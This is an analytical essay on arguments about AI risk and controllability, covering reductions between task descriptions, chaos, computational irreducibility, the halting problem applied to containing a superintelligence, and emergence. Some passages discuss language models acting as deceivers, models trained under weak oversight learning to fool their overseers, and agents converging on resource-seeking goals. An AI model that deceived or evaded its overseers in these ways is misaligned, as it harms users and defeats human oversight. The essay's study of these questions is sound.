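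His argument supports a claim about responsibility. He holds that when a robot kills someone, any blame belongs to the programmer or to the commander who sent a machine without common sense to do a job that needed it. One can fully agree and still think the robot was out of their control. For example, a dog's owner may be responsible for a bite because the dog was out of control.

### Chemistry, and ink on paper

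The website of If Anyone Builds It objects first to the word "mathematics". Strictly speaking, an AI is a physical machine whose operations people can describe mathematically. It can affect the world if people read its output or if the output drives a robot, just as a person can through electrical signals in the brain. Unlike a sum on a blackboard, a calculation in a computer can be one of the physical causes of a valve opening.

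The site's other reply is that the argument commits the fallacy of composition, which is inferring that a whole must have some property because its parts have it. The site points out that computers store pictures as 1s and 0s, yet the pictures may show flowers in sunlight rather than anything numerical or robotic. Human brains run on chemicals like norepinephrine, yet people think about many things besides chemistry. "Mere chemistry landed on the moon", the site adds, and chemistry also invented nuclear weapons.

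Some inferences from parts to whole are sound, such as inferring that a wall is red because all its bricks are. But the brain is a counterexample to the inference that a system can't do much harm if each of its steps is a simple process that wouldn't hurt anyone. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about everything made of simple steps. It doesn't show that any particular AI resembles a brain in what it can do. A critic could still deny that resemblance and would have to give up only the inference.

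The site ends with a challenge to say where the limit of what mathematics can do is, and how anyone knows it is there. That is a reasonable question for someone who claims to know of a limit, but failing to answer it would show only that the person doesn't know where the limit is.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a statement a "deepity" if it has two readings, one true but trivial and the other profound but false or meaningless. In *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other*, the writer Alberto Romero applies the term to the statement that AI is just linear algebra (the mathematics of grids of numbers and how to multiply them). He compares it to opening Tolstoy's novel, finding only ink marks on paper, and leaving an angry review. The trivial reading is that ChatGPT, at its lowest level, multiplies grids of numbers. The profound reading is that there is nothing more in it to study or wonder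 at. Someone who switches between the two can make the profound reading seem as certain as the trivial one.

The diagnosis fits the reassuring argument well. "It is only mathematics" is certain only as a description of the chips, and reassuring only as a description of what the machine can do. But Romero overstates his case when he calls the profound reading false. His reason is that nobody knows what emerges when so many tiny elements interact, which shows only that the profound reading is unsupported.

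### When two descriptions come to the same thing

*The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, tries to replace such examples with a general test. X is usually something impressive, such as writing poetry or planning, and Y something dull, such as predicting tokens or multiplying grids of numbers. In the test, which uses an idea from computer science, task X *reduces* to task Y if any machine that does Y can be paired with a second machine that does X by interacting with it, and the pair uses little more time, energy or money than the first machine alone. If each task reduces to the other, the post argues, it is meaningless to ask whether a machine is "really" doing one and not the other.

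Multiplying and squaring make a simple example. A machine that multiplies can square a number by multiplying it by itself. A machine that can only square needs a little help with adding, subtracting and halving, but then it can multiply any two numbers, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

For 3 and 4 this gives (49 − 9 − 16) / 2 = 12. If somebody said "it isn't really multiplying, it's just squaring", we would learn nothing about what the machine is good for.

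The post applies the same thought to a phone with a map on it. The phone only lights up pixels and doesn't produce a road. When people say that it finds the shortest way to the pub, they mean that someone who wants the shortest way can get it from the phone with little extra effort. Saying that a computer multiplies, or does any arithmetic, also depends on how people read its states, because the physical state of a chip doesn't settle whether a string of 1s and 0s stands for a number, a word or a date. On this view, a person who says "it is only mathematics" is already describing the system above the lowest level, and needs a reason for stopping at mathematics.

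The test, applied strictly, covers fewer cases than the post suggests. A very good text predictor can write poems if it is given a title and left to continue. But a machine that writes poems may be useless for predicting the next word of a contract. So writing poetry reduces to prediction but not the reverse, and the two descriptions remain different. A reduction in one direction is enough for questions of danger. If writing a convincing fraudulent letter reduces to predicting text well, then anyone with a good enough predictor has a machine for fraud, even if they call it only a predictor.

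The post says that its criterion doesn't matter for the risks of AI, because people can always restate those risks in terms of Y. Suppose someone worries that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, is dangerous because it simulates deceptive characters, and a critic replies that it only predicts how a text continues. The worry then becomes that the internet contains many conversations in which one person deceives another, training fitted the model to such text, and it will therefore respond as a deceiver would. This version is longer and avoids the word "simulates", but the risk to the user is the same.

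This is the simplest reply to the reassuring argument because it lets the argument's defender choose the vocabulary. But it doesn't show that the worry is justified. In either vocabulary, finding out whether a model continues ordinary conversations deceptively requires examining the model.

### What the reassuring argument gets right

"It only follows its program" rules something out for a listener who believes that a machine might have a will apart from its mechanism. Halpern gives an example from a 1984 Senate hearing about President Reagan's plan for laser weapons in orbit. The weapons would have had to strike at Soviet missiles so quickly that a computer might have to act in place of the president. Senators were outraged, and one suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president. Halpern complains that both sides talked as if the computer would make up its own mind, when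 the real choice was whether the president should give his orders on the spot or have them programmed in advance. The statement was informative to his listeners because they had in effect given some credence to a machine that could overrule its program, but it isn't informative in that way to someone who never believed in such a machine.

It did not answer all of the senators' fears. Joseph Biden, then a senator, worried that a computer error might provoke the Soviet Union into launching its missiles, which could happen even if the machine had no will.

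Commenters on the post about X and Y offer another defence of "it's just doing Y". One argues that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly, and that when the fit is only partial, the two descriptions can lead to different predictions in unusual situations. A commenter gives the example of Godot, a program for making video games, whose pictures look as if it simulated light, though it uses shortcuts to imitate the appearance. For an ordinary room, the choice of description makes little difference. But someone who wants to know how light would really behave in a scene full of odd reflective and translucent materials needs to take the shortcuts into account.

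Chess is a more telling case. According to one commenter, people once expected that playing chess would require a machine to have a general ability to think strategically, which would be useful in many other fields. Programmers then built excellent chess programs with methods that worked only for chess. "It isn't really thinking strategically, it's just executing a chess algorithm" was therefore correct and useful, because people who understood this would not expect the program to be able to run a company. The same commenter describes a short program that prints a scream and a plea for mercy whenever someone presses a button. In people those words are good evidence of pain, but anyone who knows how the program works will not treat them as evidence that it feels pain.

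The post replies that nobody claims chess programs think strategically, and that the silly statement would be that they don't play chess but merely search through moves. Halpern comes close to saying this. He argues that the computer "does not play chess at all", because the game tests human concentration, memory and patience, and the computer has no trouble with any of these. One can use the word "play" that way, but the computer will still beat its human opponent. Of the two denials, only the one about strategy lets us predict something about how the machine will behave elsewhere.

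The author largely accepts the point about partial fit and says that every such description holds only within limits. For example, a desktop computer multiplies numbers at room temperature but not in the atmosphere of the Sun. The remaining disagreement is about how wide those limits are for a particular machine, and arguing about the word "really" won't settle it.

### What would repair the argument

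The chess case shows how an argument from mechanism can succeed. A program whose only output is a legal chess move can't send an email, whatever goes on inside it. To repair the reassuring argument, its defenders have to replace the claim that arithmetic is harmless with a demonstration that this particular mechanism cannot produce the feared behaviour in the setting where people use it.

Lovelace supplied a model for such a demonstration. Before the Analytical Engine, Babbage had designed the Difference Engine, which could only add. It could list the square numbers by starting with 1 and adding 3 to get 4, then 5 to get 9, then 7 to get 16. Each number added is 2 more than the last, so the machine never had to multiply. With seven columns, it could produce exact tables for any formula built from powers of x up to x⁶, but could at best approximate other formulas. A mathematician can therefore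 work out, from the fact that the machine could only add, precisely which tables it could not produce exactly.

Ada Lovelace denied that there was any limit to the Analytical Engine's powers, and modern computers resemble it in this respect, so "it only computes" is a poor basis for reassurance. A limit has to come from something more specific, such as the size of a network, the outputs available to it or, as some defenders argue, the way its makers trained it.

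People often argue for a narrower limit, that a language model cannot plan because it only predicts the next word. Planning means choosing what to do now based on what will come later. A language model produces one token at a time and has no separate stage at which it composes the whole text. If it really couldn't plan, it couldn't carry out harmful schemes that require planning, and the argument would have some force.

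But producing words one at a time doesn't rule out planning. The probability of a whole text is always equal to a product of probabilities for single words:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability of the second word given the first. A poet might toss a coin to decide whether a phrase will end in "moon" or "night", and then put "silver" before "moon" or "starry" before "night". The poet plans, in a small way, by choosing the last word first. A next-word predictor can produce the same phrases with the same frequencies. It gives "silver" and "starry" a probability of ½ each, then gives "moon" a probability of 1 after "silver" and "night" a probability of 1 after "starry". The same calculation works for any writer and any length of text, however much planning went into it. So we cannot infer from the form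 of a machine's output that the machine does not plan.

No one can infer that it does, either. A short list of probabilities would be enough for two phrases. *Against LLM reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the corresponding point that training on next-token prediction shapes what the models write but leaves open how they work inside. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the models with people, who at one level of description also predict what they will sense next. That comparison will persuade mainly readers who accept this account of the brain, which the example of the poet's coin does not require.

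There is also some direct evidence against the claim that next-word predictors cannot plan. According to the essay *The Cathedral and the Stones*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming poem, picked out possible rhymes before it wrote the line that led to them. This is very modest planning, and a defender of the claim may still hold that the plans a catastrophe would require are far beyond such a model. To support that, they would need to find out how far ahead the model can plan, including when it can write its plan down and read it back.

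## Predictability: why a determined system can still surprise

Turing's small program on the Manchester computer followed fixed rules, yet he defied anyone to predict its replies. Considering what a person would have to do to predict a system helps explain how both can be true.

One can always find out what a determined system will do by running it, or a copy of it. Someone who puts £100 into an account at 5% interest can find the balance after 30 years by adding 5% thirty times. A shortcut, calculating 100 × 1.05³⁰, gives the same answer of £432.19 without working out the balances in between. A coarse-grained prediction leaves out detail, such as that the balance will be several hundred pounds.

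Developers mostly predict an AI model's behaviour by running it on test cases before release, so they learn what it does with the inputs they tried. To predict what it does with other inputs, they need a shortcut that doesn't require running the model, or a question broad enough to answer without the details.

### An error that doubles

Biologists use a formula called the logistic map as a toy model of an animal population. The population x is a fraction of the largest possible one, and each generation follows from the last by the rule

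x → 4x(1 − x)

From 0.2, the next value is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the one after that is 4 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.9216. The rule involves no chance, so starting from exactly 0.2 always gives the same sequence. The table compares that sequence with one that starts one millionth higher.

| Step | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.200001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200000 | 0.200001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.585421 | 0.585381 | 0.00004 |
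| 10 | 0.147837 | 0.148746 | 0.0009 |
| 15 | 0.003936 | 0.010723 | 0.007 |
| 16 | 0.015682 | 0.042433 | 0.03 |
| 17 | 0.061745 | 0.162529 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 0.231730 | 0.544455 | 0.31 |
| 19 | 0.712124 | 0.992095 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.820014 | 0.031369 | 0.79 |

We can explain the gap's growth with trigonometry. If we write x as sin²θ, the rule turns it into 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle θ, and so doubles the difference between two angles. The gap between the values of x grows less evenly, and even shrinks between steps 18 and 19, but on average it also doubles. Twenty doublings multiply an error by 2²⁰, or about a million, so an error of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range.

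Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends an accurate prediction by only about ten steps, because the error doubles at each step and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to the starting value chaos.

The calculation with angles also provides a shortcut. After n steps, the value is sin²(2ⁿθ), where θ is the starting angle, so a person who knew the starting value exactly could calculate step 1,000 directly. Missing digits in the starting value are what prevent prediction in a chaotic system, and they can do so even when there is a formula. Coarse-grained prediction is still possible. From almost any starting value, about a third of the values in a long run will be below 0.25, though someone with a slightly wrong starting value can't predict which ones.

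### Rules without a known shortcut

Programs usually have the opposite problem: people know the starting state exactly but may have no shortcut for predicting the result. A simple example is a cellular automaton made of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once by a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Under Rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 or if the pair made up of the cell and its right neighbour contains a 1, but not if both are true. Both rows below start from a single 1 surrounded by 0s.

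| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. After 2, 4, 8 or any other power of two steps, only the two outermost 1s are left, so after 1,024 steps the only 1s will be 1,024 cells to either side of the starting cell. The middle column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues in a way that looks random.

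The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, who has studied such rules since the early 1980s, thinks there is no shortcut for predicting what many of them do. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is, in effect, to run the same computation.

The philosopher Mark Bedau had based his concept of weak emergence on a similar idea in the 1990s. He defined a property of a whole as weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and their starting state, but people can derive it only by simulating the system. His example was the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, a live cell survives if two or three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step.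 One figure of five live cells, on an otherwise empty grid, keeps growing and changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into still or simply repeating shapes. Anyone can find that number by running the rules, but it isn't apparent from reading them.

Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, ran the game 3,030 times on a grid of 201 by 201 cells, with each run lasting 5,000 steps. He varied the share of cells alive at the start from 0% to 100%. When that share was between about 7% and 70%, the great majority of runs ended with about 2.9% of cells alive. These results make it easy to predict the final density, but not the fate of a particular cell.

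Schmickl tried and failed to derive the 2.9% density from the rules with simpler models, and concludes that it may be strongly emergent. The density fits Bedau's definition of weak emergence much better. It isn't strongly emergent in Broad's sense, because a simulation containing only the rules and a starting grid produces it. The failure of a couple of models also doesn't show that nobody will find a better one.

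### What is proved about irreducibility

Parts of the case for irreducibility are theorems. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a computer can solve some problems within a given time that no program can solve in much less, so some computations have no large shortcut. Matthew Cook proved, in work published in 2004, that Rule 110, another rule for a row of cells, can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that if many processors working together could forecast Rule 110 drastically faster than by running it step by step, they could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

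In 2019, it was still unknown whether finding the nth cell of Rule 30's middle column takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n, and Wolfram offered $10,000 for an answer. His more general claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is that nearly all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. He relies on this principle to argue that irreducibility is everywhere. It is a hypothesis with many suggestive examples behind it, so we can't apply it to a chatbot as if it were a theorem.

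Wolfram himself doubts that computational irreducibility applies to chatbots in a simple way. In most neural networks, the input passes through once to produce the output, and he thinks a computation that shallow can't be irreducible. ChatGPT also takes as input the text it has produced so far. He suspects this would let it, or a larger version of it, carry out any computation in principle, but he thought that in practice almost all its computations were shallow. He wrote that in March 2023, when developers had not yet trained models to write out pages of working before answering, so his practical estimate may no longer hold.

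### Surprises and guarantees

Wolfram argues that nobody can guarantee an AI will never do anything bad if its behaviour or that of its surroundings is irreducible, and that the only systematic remedy is to give up the full power of computation. In Reason's interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), he said that an AI restricted to what people can predict "can't do very much". Yampolskiy makes a similar argument from unpredictability. Wolfram also doubts, on the same principle, that people can look inside such a system and find a simple explanation for what it did.

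Wolfram's later essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs* gives examples that show why he worries. He searched through tiny Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. One, with only four internal states, correctly adds 1 to every number up to 62, but returns 72 when given 63. Another gives sensible outputs for inputs below 42, but given 42 it keeps writing on more and more tape forever. Both machines are completely determined by their rules, yet a tester who had tried every input up to 40 would have found nothing wrong with either.

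But in two cases, the same essay proves general facts about what a system will do. One is a cellular automaton that is meant to double the length of a block of cells. The pattern inside looks random, and so does the time it takes to settle. Wolfram still proves that it always settles and never spreads too far, because a layer of cells at its edge either stays where it is or moves inwards. The other is a two-state machine that adds 1. Wolfram had a computer find a formal proof that covers all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

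Some guarantees are possible even for Rule 30. A cell can change only if it or one of its neighbours is 1, so the pattern spreads by at most one cell per step, and a cell 5,000 places from the starting cell will still be 0 after 4,999 steps. The two leftmost cells of the pattern are 1 at every step after the start. Wolfram calls such features "pockets of computational reducibility" and holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them.

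Pockets of predictable behaviour weaken the inference from irreducibility to danger a good deal. Someone who wants an assurance about an AI only needs to predict whether it will cause serious harm, not every word it will produce, though whether it causes harm may or may not fall in a pocket. Wolfram also argues that there is little point in running a program whose results people can completely foresee. That seems right, and it is why Lovelace expected so much from the Analytical Engine. But people can know some things about a result without foreseeing all of it. Someone multiplying two long numbers on a calculator doesn't know the answer in advance but does know that the calculator will only display digits.

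### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Irreducibility concerns how much work it takes to find out what happens in a particular case. Wolfram notes in *What Is Ruliology?* that questions about what happens over infinite time may even be undecidable. A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure always finishes and gives the right answer for every program.

The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Work that Turing and Alonzo Church published in 1936 shows that no general procedure can answer it. The proof supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction:

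1. Suppose a checker H takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether the program stops on that input.
2. Write a new program D. Given the text of a program P, D asks H whether P stops when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D loops forever. If H answers that D loops, D stops.

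H is wrong about D either way, so there is no such checker.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No procedure can tell for every program whether it has such a property. To see why, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program prints the number 7 for at least one input. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I, discards anything T prints, and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 if and only if T stops on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. With small changes, the same argument works for any other property of this kind.

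The restriction to what a program computes is important, because other properties that differ between programs can be easy to check. For example, anyone can find out whether a program is longer than a thousand lines by counting them.

### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint of a paper that a journal published in 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use these results to argue that people could not contain a superintelligence, a machine much more intelligent than any person. They generously assume that people can write exact code for control strategies that would keep everyone safe, then ask whether a program could apply them. Such a program would need a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether another program R with input D will harm people. A second function, Control, would block R if it will and let it run if it won't.

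Their proof follows the pattern above. They define a program, HaltHarm, that runs any program T on any input I and harms people once T stops. T is cut off from the world, so it can't do harm while it runs. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops on I, so a function Harm that worked for every program would solve the halting problem. They also assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input, and conclude that no one can compute whether to contain it.

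The theorem correctly rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but people who want to contain an AI may be able to manage with less. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to run otherwise. A more cautious checker could answer "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know", and block everything in the last two groups. Given HaltHarm, it could notice the call to HarmHumans and block the program without working out whether T ever stops. The theorem shows that any checker that blocks every harmful program must also block some harmless ones, but it doesn't show whether these mistakes would be rare enough for the checker to be useful.

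People can sometimes work out whether particular programs halt, and they have since done so for the paper's own example of the difficulty. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before it stops. The paper cites a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 the members of an online project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops runs for more steps than that. The proof settled the halting question for nearly 17 trillion machines, using different methods for different groups. Six-state machines are much harder. The record holder that the paper cites writes more than 10^18,267 symbols.

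Programmers have also proved things about useful software. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, reported a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, always behaves as a precise specification requires. The code is about 8,700 lines in the programming language C, and the proof assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. The team proved this about seL4 even though C can express any program that Alfonseca and colleagues have in mind and the halting problem for C programs is undecidable.

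Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the appeal to verification and reply that it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. This is the more persuasive part of their case, but it is a judgement about what engineers can manage, which the theorem doesn't support. It also points to a problem that their generous assumption set aside, which is that nobody can specify "does not harm people" as exactly as the team that verified seL4 could specify what an operating system should do.

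Real computers also have limited memory, while the theorems need machines whose memory can grow without limit. A device with ten bits of memory can be in only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. If it runs for 1,024 steps without stopping or receiving new input, it must have been in some state twice. Since its state determines what comes next, it will repeat the same loop forever. So we can find out whether it stops by running it for 1,024 steps. In practice, this method soon becomes useless as memory grows. Schmickl's grid of 40,401 cells, for example, has about 10^12,162 possible states.

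A limit on running time is more practical. If the operators cut HaltHarm off after a million steps, they can run a copy in isolation for a million steps and see whether it reaches the harmful routine. Likewise, a language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it always stops if its operator limits its answers to 1,000 tokens. The serious obstacle to testing it is the number of possible prompts, not undecidability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 different prompts of 1,000 tokens, and no one can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

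Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, and are confident for all practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the halting problem is just as undecidable for ordinary software, so there must be another reason to treat the two differently.

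### Unpredictable details, predictable outcomes

A system's overall behaviour can be much easier to predict than its details. Air molecules in a bottle collide billions of times a second, and each collision magnifies small errors, so nobody can predict where a given molecule will be a moment later. But anyone can predict that the pressure will double if a piston slowly squeezes the air into half the space at the same temperature. Shalizi uses pressure as an example of a property that no single molecule has but that people can explain, and even predict well in advance, from the molecules. Under his definition, higher-level variables are emergent if people can predict them more efficiently than the lower-level ones. Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to predict, contrary to what the alarming argument assumes.

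The pressure is steady because the molecules are numerous and almost independent. If each of N molecules is equally likely to be in either half of the bottle, the number in the left half typically differs from N/2 by about √N/2. For 100 molecules, that means 50 give or take 5, or 10%. For the roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a litre of air, the typical deviation is less than one part in 100 billion. Wolfram suggested to Reason that a society of many AIs would be more stable than a single one in charge of everything. The same arithmetic supports him if the AIs make independent mistakes, but not if they are a million copies of one model, because a prompt that misleads one copy will tend to mislead the others.

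Outcomes can also be predictable for a quite different reason, which is that a system steers towards them. An amateur who plays a strong chess program can't foresee its moves. If he could, he would be able to play as well as it does. But he can foresee that he will lose. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and the formula behind them gives a player who is weaker by d points an expected score of

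1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. An amateur rated 1,500 who faces a program rated 3,500 has d = 2,000, so he can expect about one point in 100,000 games. The formula is crude for such a wide gap, but nobody would bet on the amateur. He bases his prediction on two things: what the program is trying to reach, and its record of reaching it. If somebody had set the same program to lose as quickly as possible, he would predict the opposite result, with no better idea of the individual moves.

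Yudkowsky's view of AI follows the same pattern as this example. He claims to know how building a superintelligent machine would end for people, but not what the machine would do. MIRI (2025), the research institute he co-founded, reports that he even dislikes the phrase "AI risk", because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for the Earth.

Yudkowsky and Wolfram discussed the subject for more than four hours in November 2024. According to the description of the episode, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens human existence, mainly because it is hard to align with human values and may develop goals that diverge from them. Wolfram acknowledged possible risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily come to pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.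 A blog post about the conversation, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), adds that Wolfram brought up irreducibility throughout and said he had long been used to computers smarter than himself. According to the post, the two understood each other best in the fourth hour.

On LessWrong, where many readers share Yudkowsky's worries, one listener complains in the comments on *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion* that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility although Yudkowsky's argument didn't seem to depend on it. The post itself gives Wolfram more credit. It reports that he came to accept that training would probably leave an AI with some goal nobody intended, and then asked whether an arbitrary goal is, on average, deadly to people. He didn't share Yudkowsky's intuition that it is.

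The complaint about irreducibility seems fair. If everybody can foresee the result of a chess program's game but nobody can foresee its moves, then the unpredictability of a machine's steps is no reason to doubt a forecast of where they lead, though it is no reason to believe one either. People can forecast the chess result because they know the program was built to win and can look up thousands of its games. There is no such record for machines that don't exist yet, and how far training gives a system a lasting goal of any sort is what Wolfram was asking about. A person who wants to know whether a particular AI will do harm has to find out what it tends to bring about, in which settings, and what could stop it. They can't learn this from the fact that the AI runs on fixed rules or that its steps can't all be foreseen.

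## Emergence and complexity: the argument that AI must be out of control

A program with a handful of rules can already surprise its author, and a large neural network has billions of weights. People who argue that AI is out of control often start from that size and tangle:

1. AI systems are complex, or emergent.
2. Complex or emergent systems resist prediction and control.
3. So AI systems resist prediction and control.

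The conclusion that AI resists control is weaker than the one people usually draw, which is that AI is out of control. Horses resist control, and people have ridden them for thousands of years. To reach the stronger conclusion, the argument would also have to show that AI's resistance is too strong for the means people have of controlling it. Premise 2 also doesn't specify whether it covers all complex systems or most of them. A single complex system under good control would refute the claim about all of them, while the claim about most of them makes the conclusion only probable, and only if AI is a typical case.

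### Roads, germs and neural networks

AI researchers who make more careful versions of the argument use "complex" in a technical sense, not as a synonym for "complicated". They compare neural networks to complex adaptive systems, which consist of many interacting parts that adapt to their surroundings and to one another. Standard examples are traffic, ecosystems, financial markets and populations of bacteria. The researchers argue that straightforward attempts to control such systems tend to go wrong. For example, a park might bring in a predator to reduce an invasive species, but the predator eats native animals too. A central bank can lower interest rates to encourage growth and lead investors to take risks that end in a crash.

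Road building shows how this can happen. Suppose a trip into a city takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on the road. With 2,000 cars, it takes 30 minutes. The city then widens the road, which cuts the delay to one minute for every 200 cars and the trip to 20 minutes. But if people are willing to drive whenever the trip takes less than 30 minutes, more of them will drive until there are 4,000 cars and the trip takes 30 minutes again.

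The cause is feedback, meaning that the result of the intervention changes the conditions it was meant to improve. The researchers' other main reason is emergence, by which they mean that large-scale behaviour is hard to reduce to the behaviour of the parts. They therefore think standard engineering methods help less than usual. Engineers add spare parts so that a machine can survive a failure, but spare capacity can also offset an attempt to change the system. When one street is closed, for example, drivers move to the next. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, so disabling one copy may change very little.

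Two common methods of prediction also don't suit complex systems. The parts interact too much to study separately and then add up the results, but they are too organised for statistics that treat them as independent. One can't treat a network's weights as almost independent, as one can the molecules of air in a bottle.

The most worrying part of the argument is that large networks might develop goals that nobody gave them. The argument compares them to ant colonies, which find food and defend their nests although each ant follows simple rules, and to organisations, many of which come to protect and enlarge themselves whatever their founders wanted. The claim about networks could turn out to be false, so it isn't a tautology, but ants and bureaucracies are weak evidence for it. Natural selection shaped the behaviour of ant colonies, and bureaucracies consist of people with careers to look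 after, but neither is true of a network's weights.

Defenders of the comparison have two answers. The first is that groups of neurons inside a network might behave like agents, much as a compulsion can resist a person's efforts to get rid of it. The second, which has much better support, is that a network in use belongs to a larger system of users, companies and other programs, which do adapt. For example, when a developer blocks one way of making a chatbot misbehave, some users look for another. But the network's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again, so the comparison with bacteria fits the whole service better than it fits the network.

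Researchers who argue this way don't generally conclude that control is hopeless. They recommend strict oversight from the beginning of training, because a model trained under weak oversight may learn to fool its overseers and then get better at it as the oversight improves. They also suggest training models to accept shutdown and to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point.

### Whether "complex" already means "hard to control"

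Some critics find premise 2 partly circular. People may call a system complex because they find it hard to understand, and systems that are hard to understand are hard to control. If "complex" just means "hard to understand", the premise adds little to the definition of the word, and nobody can establish that an AI is complex without first showing that it is hard to understand.

The charge fails if the argument relies on feedback and adaptation instead. An engineer can check for feedback by changing a system's output and seeing whether its later inputs change. They can check for adaptation by repeating an intervention and seeing whether the response changes, as when an antibiotic dose that killed nearly all the bacteria last year kills only half this year. Neither check requires knowing how hard the system is to control. A thermostat with its heater has feedback but doesn't adapt, bacteria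 have both properties, and a pocket calculator has neither. So these properties distinguish some systems from others, unlike "made of many interacting parts".

Feedback loops still don't show, by themselves, that control will fail. People install thermostats because feedback makes a room's temperature easier to control. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people grew less careful as cases fell and more careful as cases rose, which seemed to keep the reproduction number (how many others an infected person infects on average) close to 1. This feedback made the number easier to predict but harder for governments to lower. Likewise, a planner who knows when people are willing to drive can predict exactly how the road widening will fail.

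A list of complex systems that people failed to control doesn't show how common such failures are. Germs are usually on the list because they evolve resistance to drugs, yet vaccination wiped out smallpox. Using complexity as evidence that AI must be out of control requires a comparison with other systems, which the examples don't provide.

Critics also object that most of the examples describe a single attempt, whereas people learn from failures and try again. If the city in the example charges a toll, so that drivers set out only when the trip takes less than 20 minutes, the wider road will settle at 2,000 cars and a 20-minute trip. This objection is strong for traffic, but for AI it depends on whether people notice the early failures and whether those failures are small enough to recover from. The two sides of the debate disagree about this.

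### Yampolskiy's proof

Another defence of premise 2 appeals to intelligence instead of complexity. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy offers a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

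At most, the proof rules out complete prediction by an unaided person. Someone can predict a champion's moves in simple endgames without being a champion, and can predict a machine's decisions by running a copy of it without becoming as smart as the machine. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can predict such a system's actions "precisely and consistently", and he grants that statistical forecasts may do better than chance. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes become predictable when described more coarsely, even though there is no shortcut for predicting their details.

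He concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though people can still aim for safer AI. He is probably right about the impossibility. But nothing is 100% safe, not even a ladder, so we can't use that standard to tell a dangerous machine from an ordinary one.

In the same paper, Yampolskiy makes a more alarming prediction, that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, which help with almost any other goal. If he is right, people can foresee something worrying about such machines. This is compatible with his proof, since an amateur at chess can foresee his defeat without foreseeing the moves. But the prediction needs separate evidence, because the proof doesn't provide any.

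### What the word "emergence" adds

In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky objects to the noun "emergence" but not to the verb. He accepts the statement that chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, because quantum electrodynamics supplies a specific, testable model. The statement "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" comes with no such model, so someone who believes it can make no new predictions about minds. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the sentence has lost any information.

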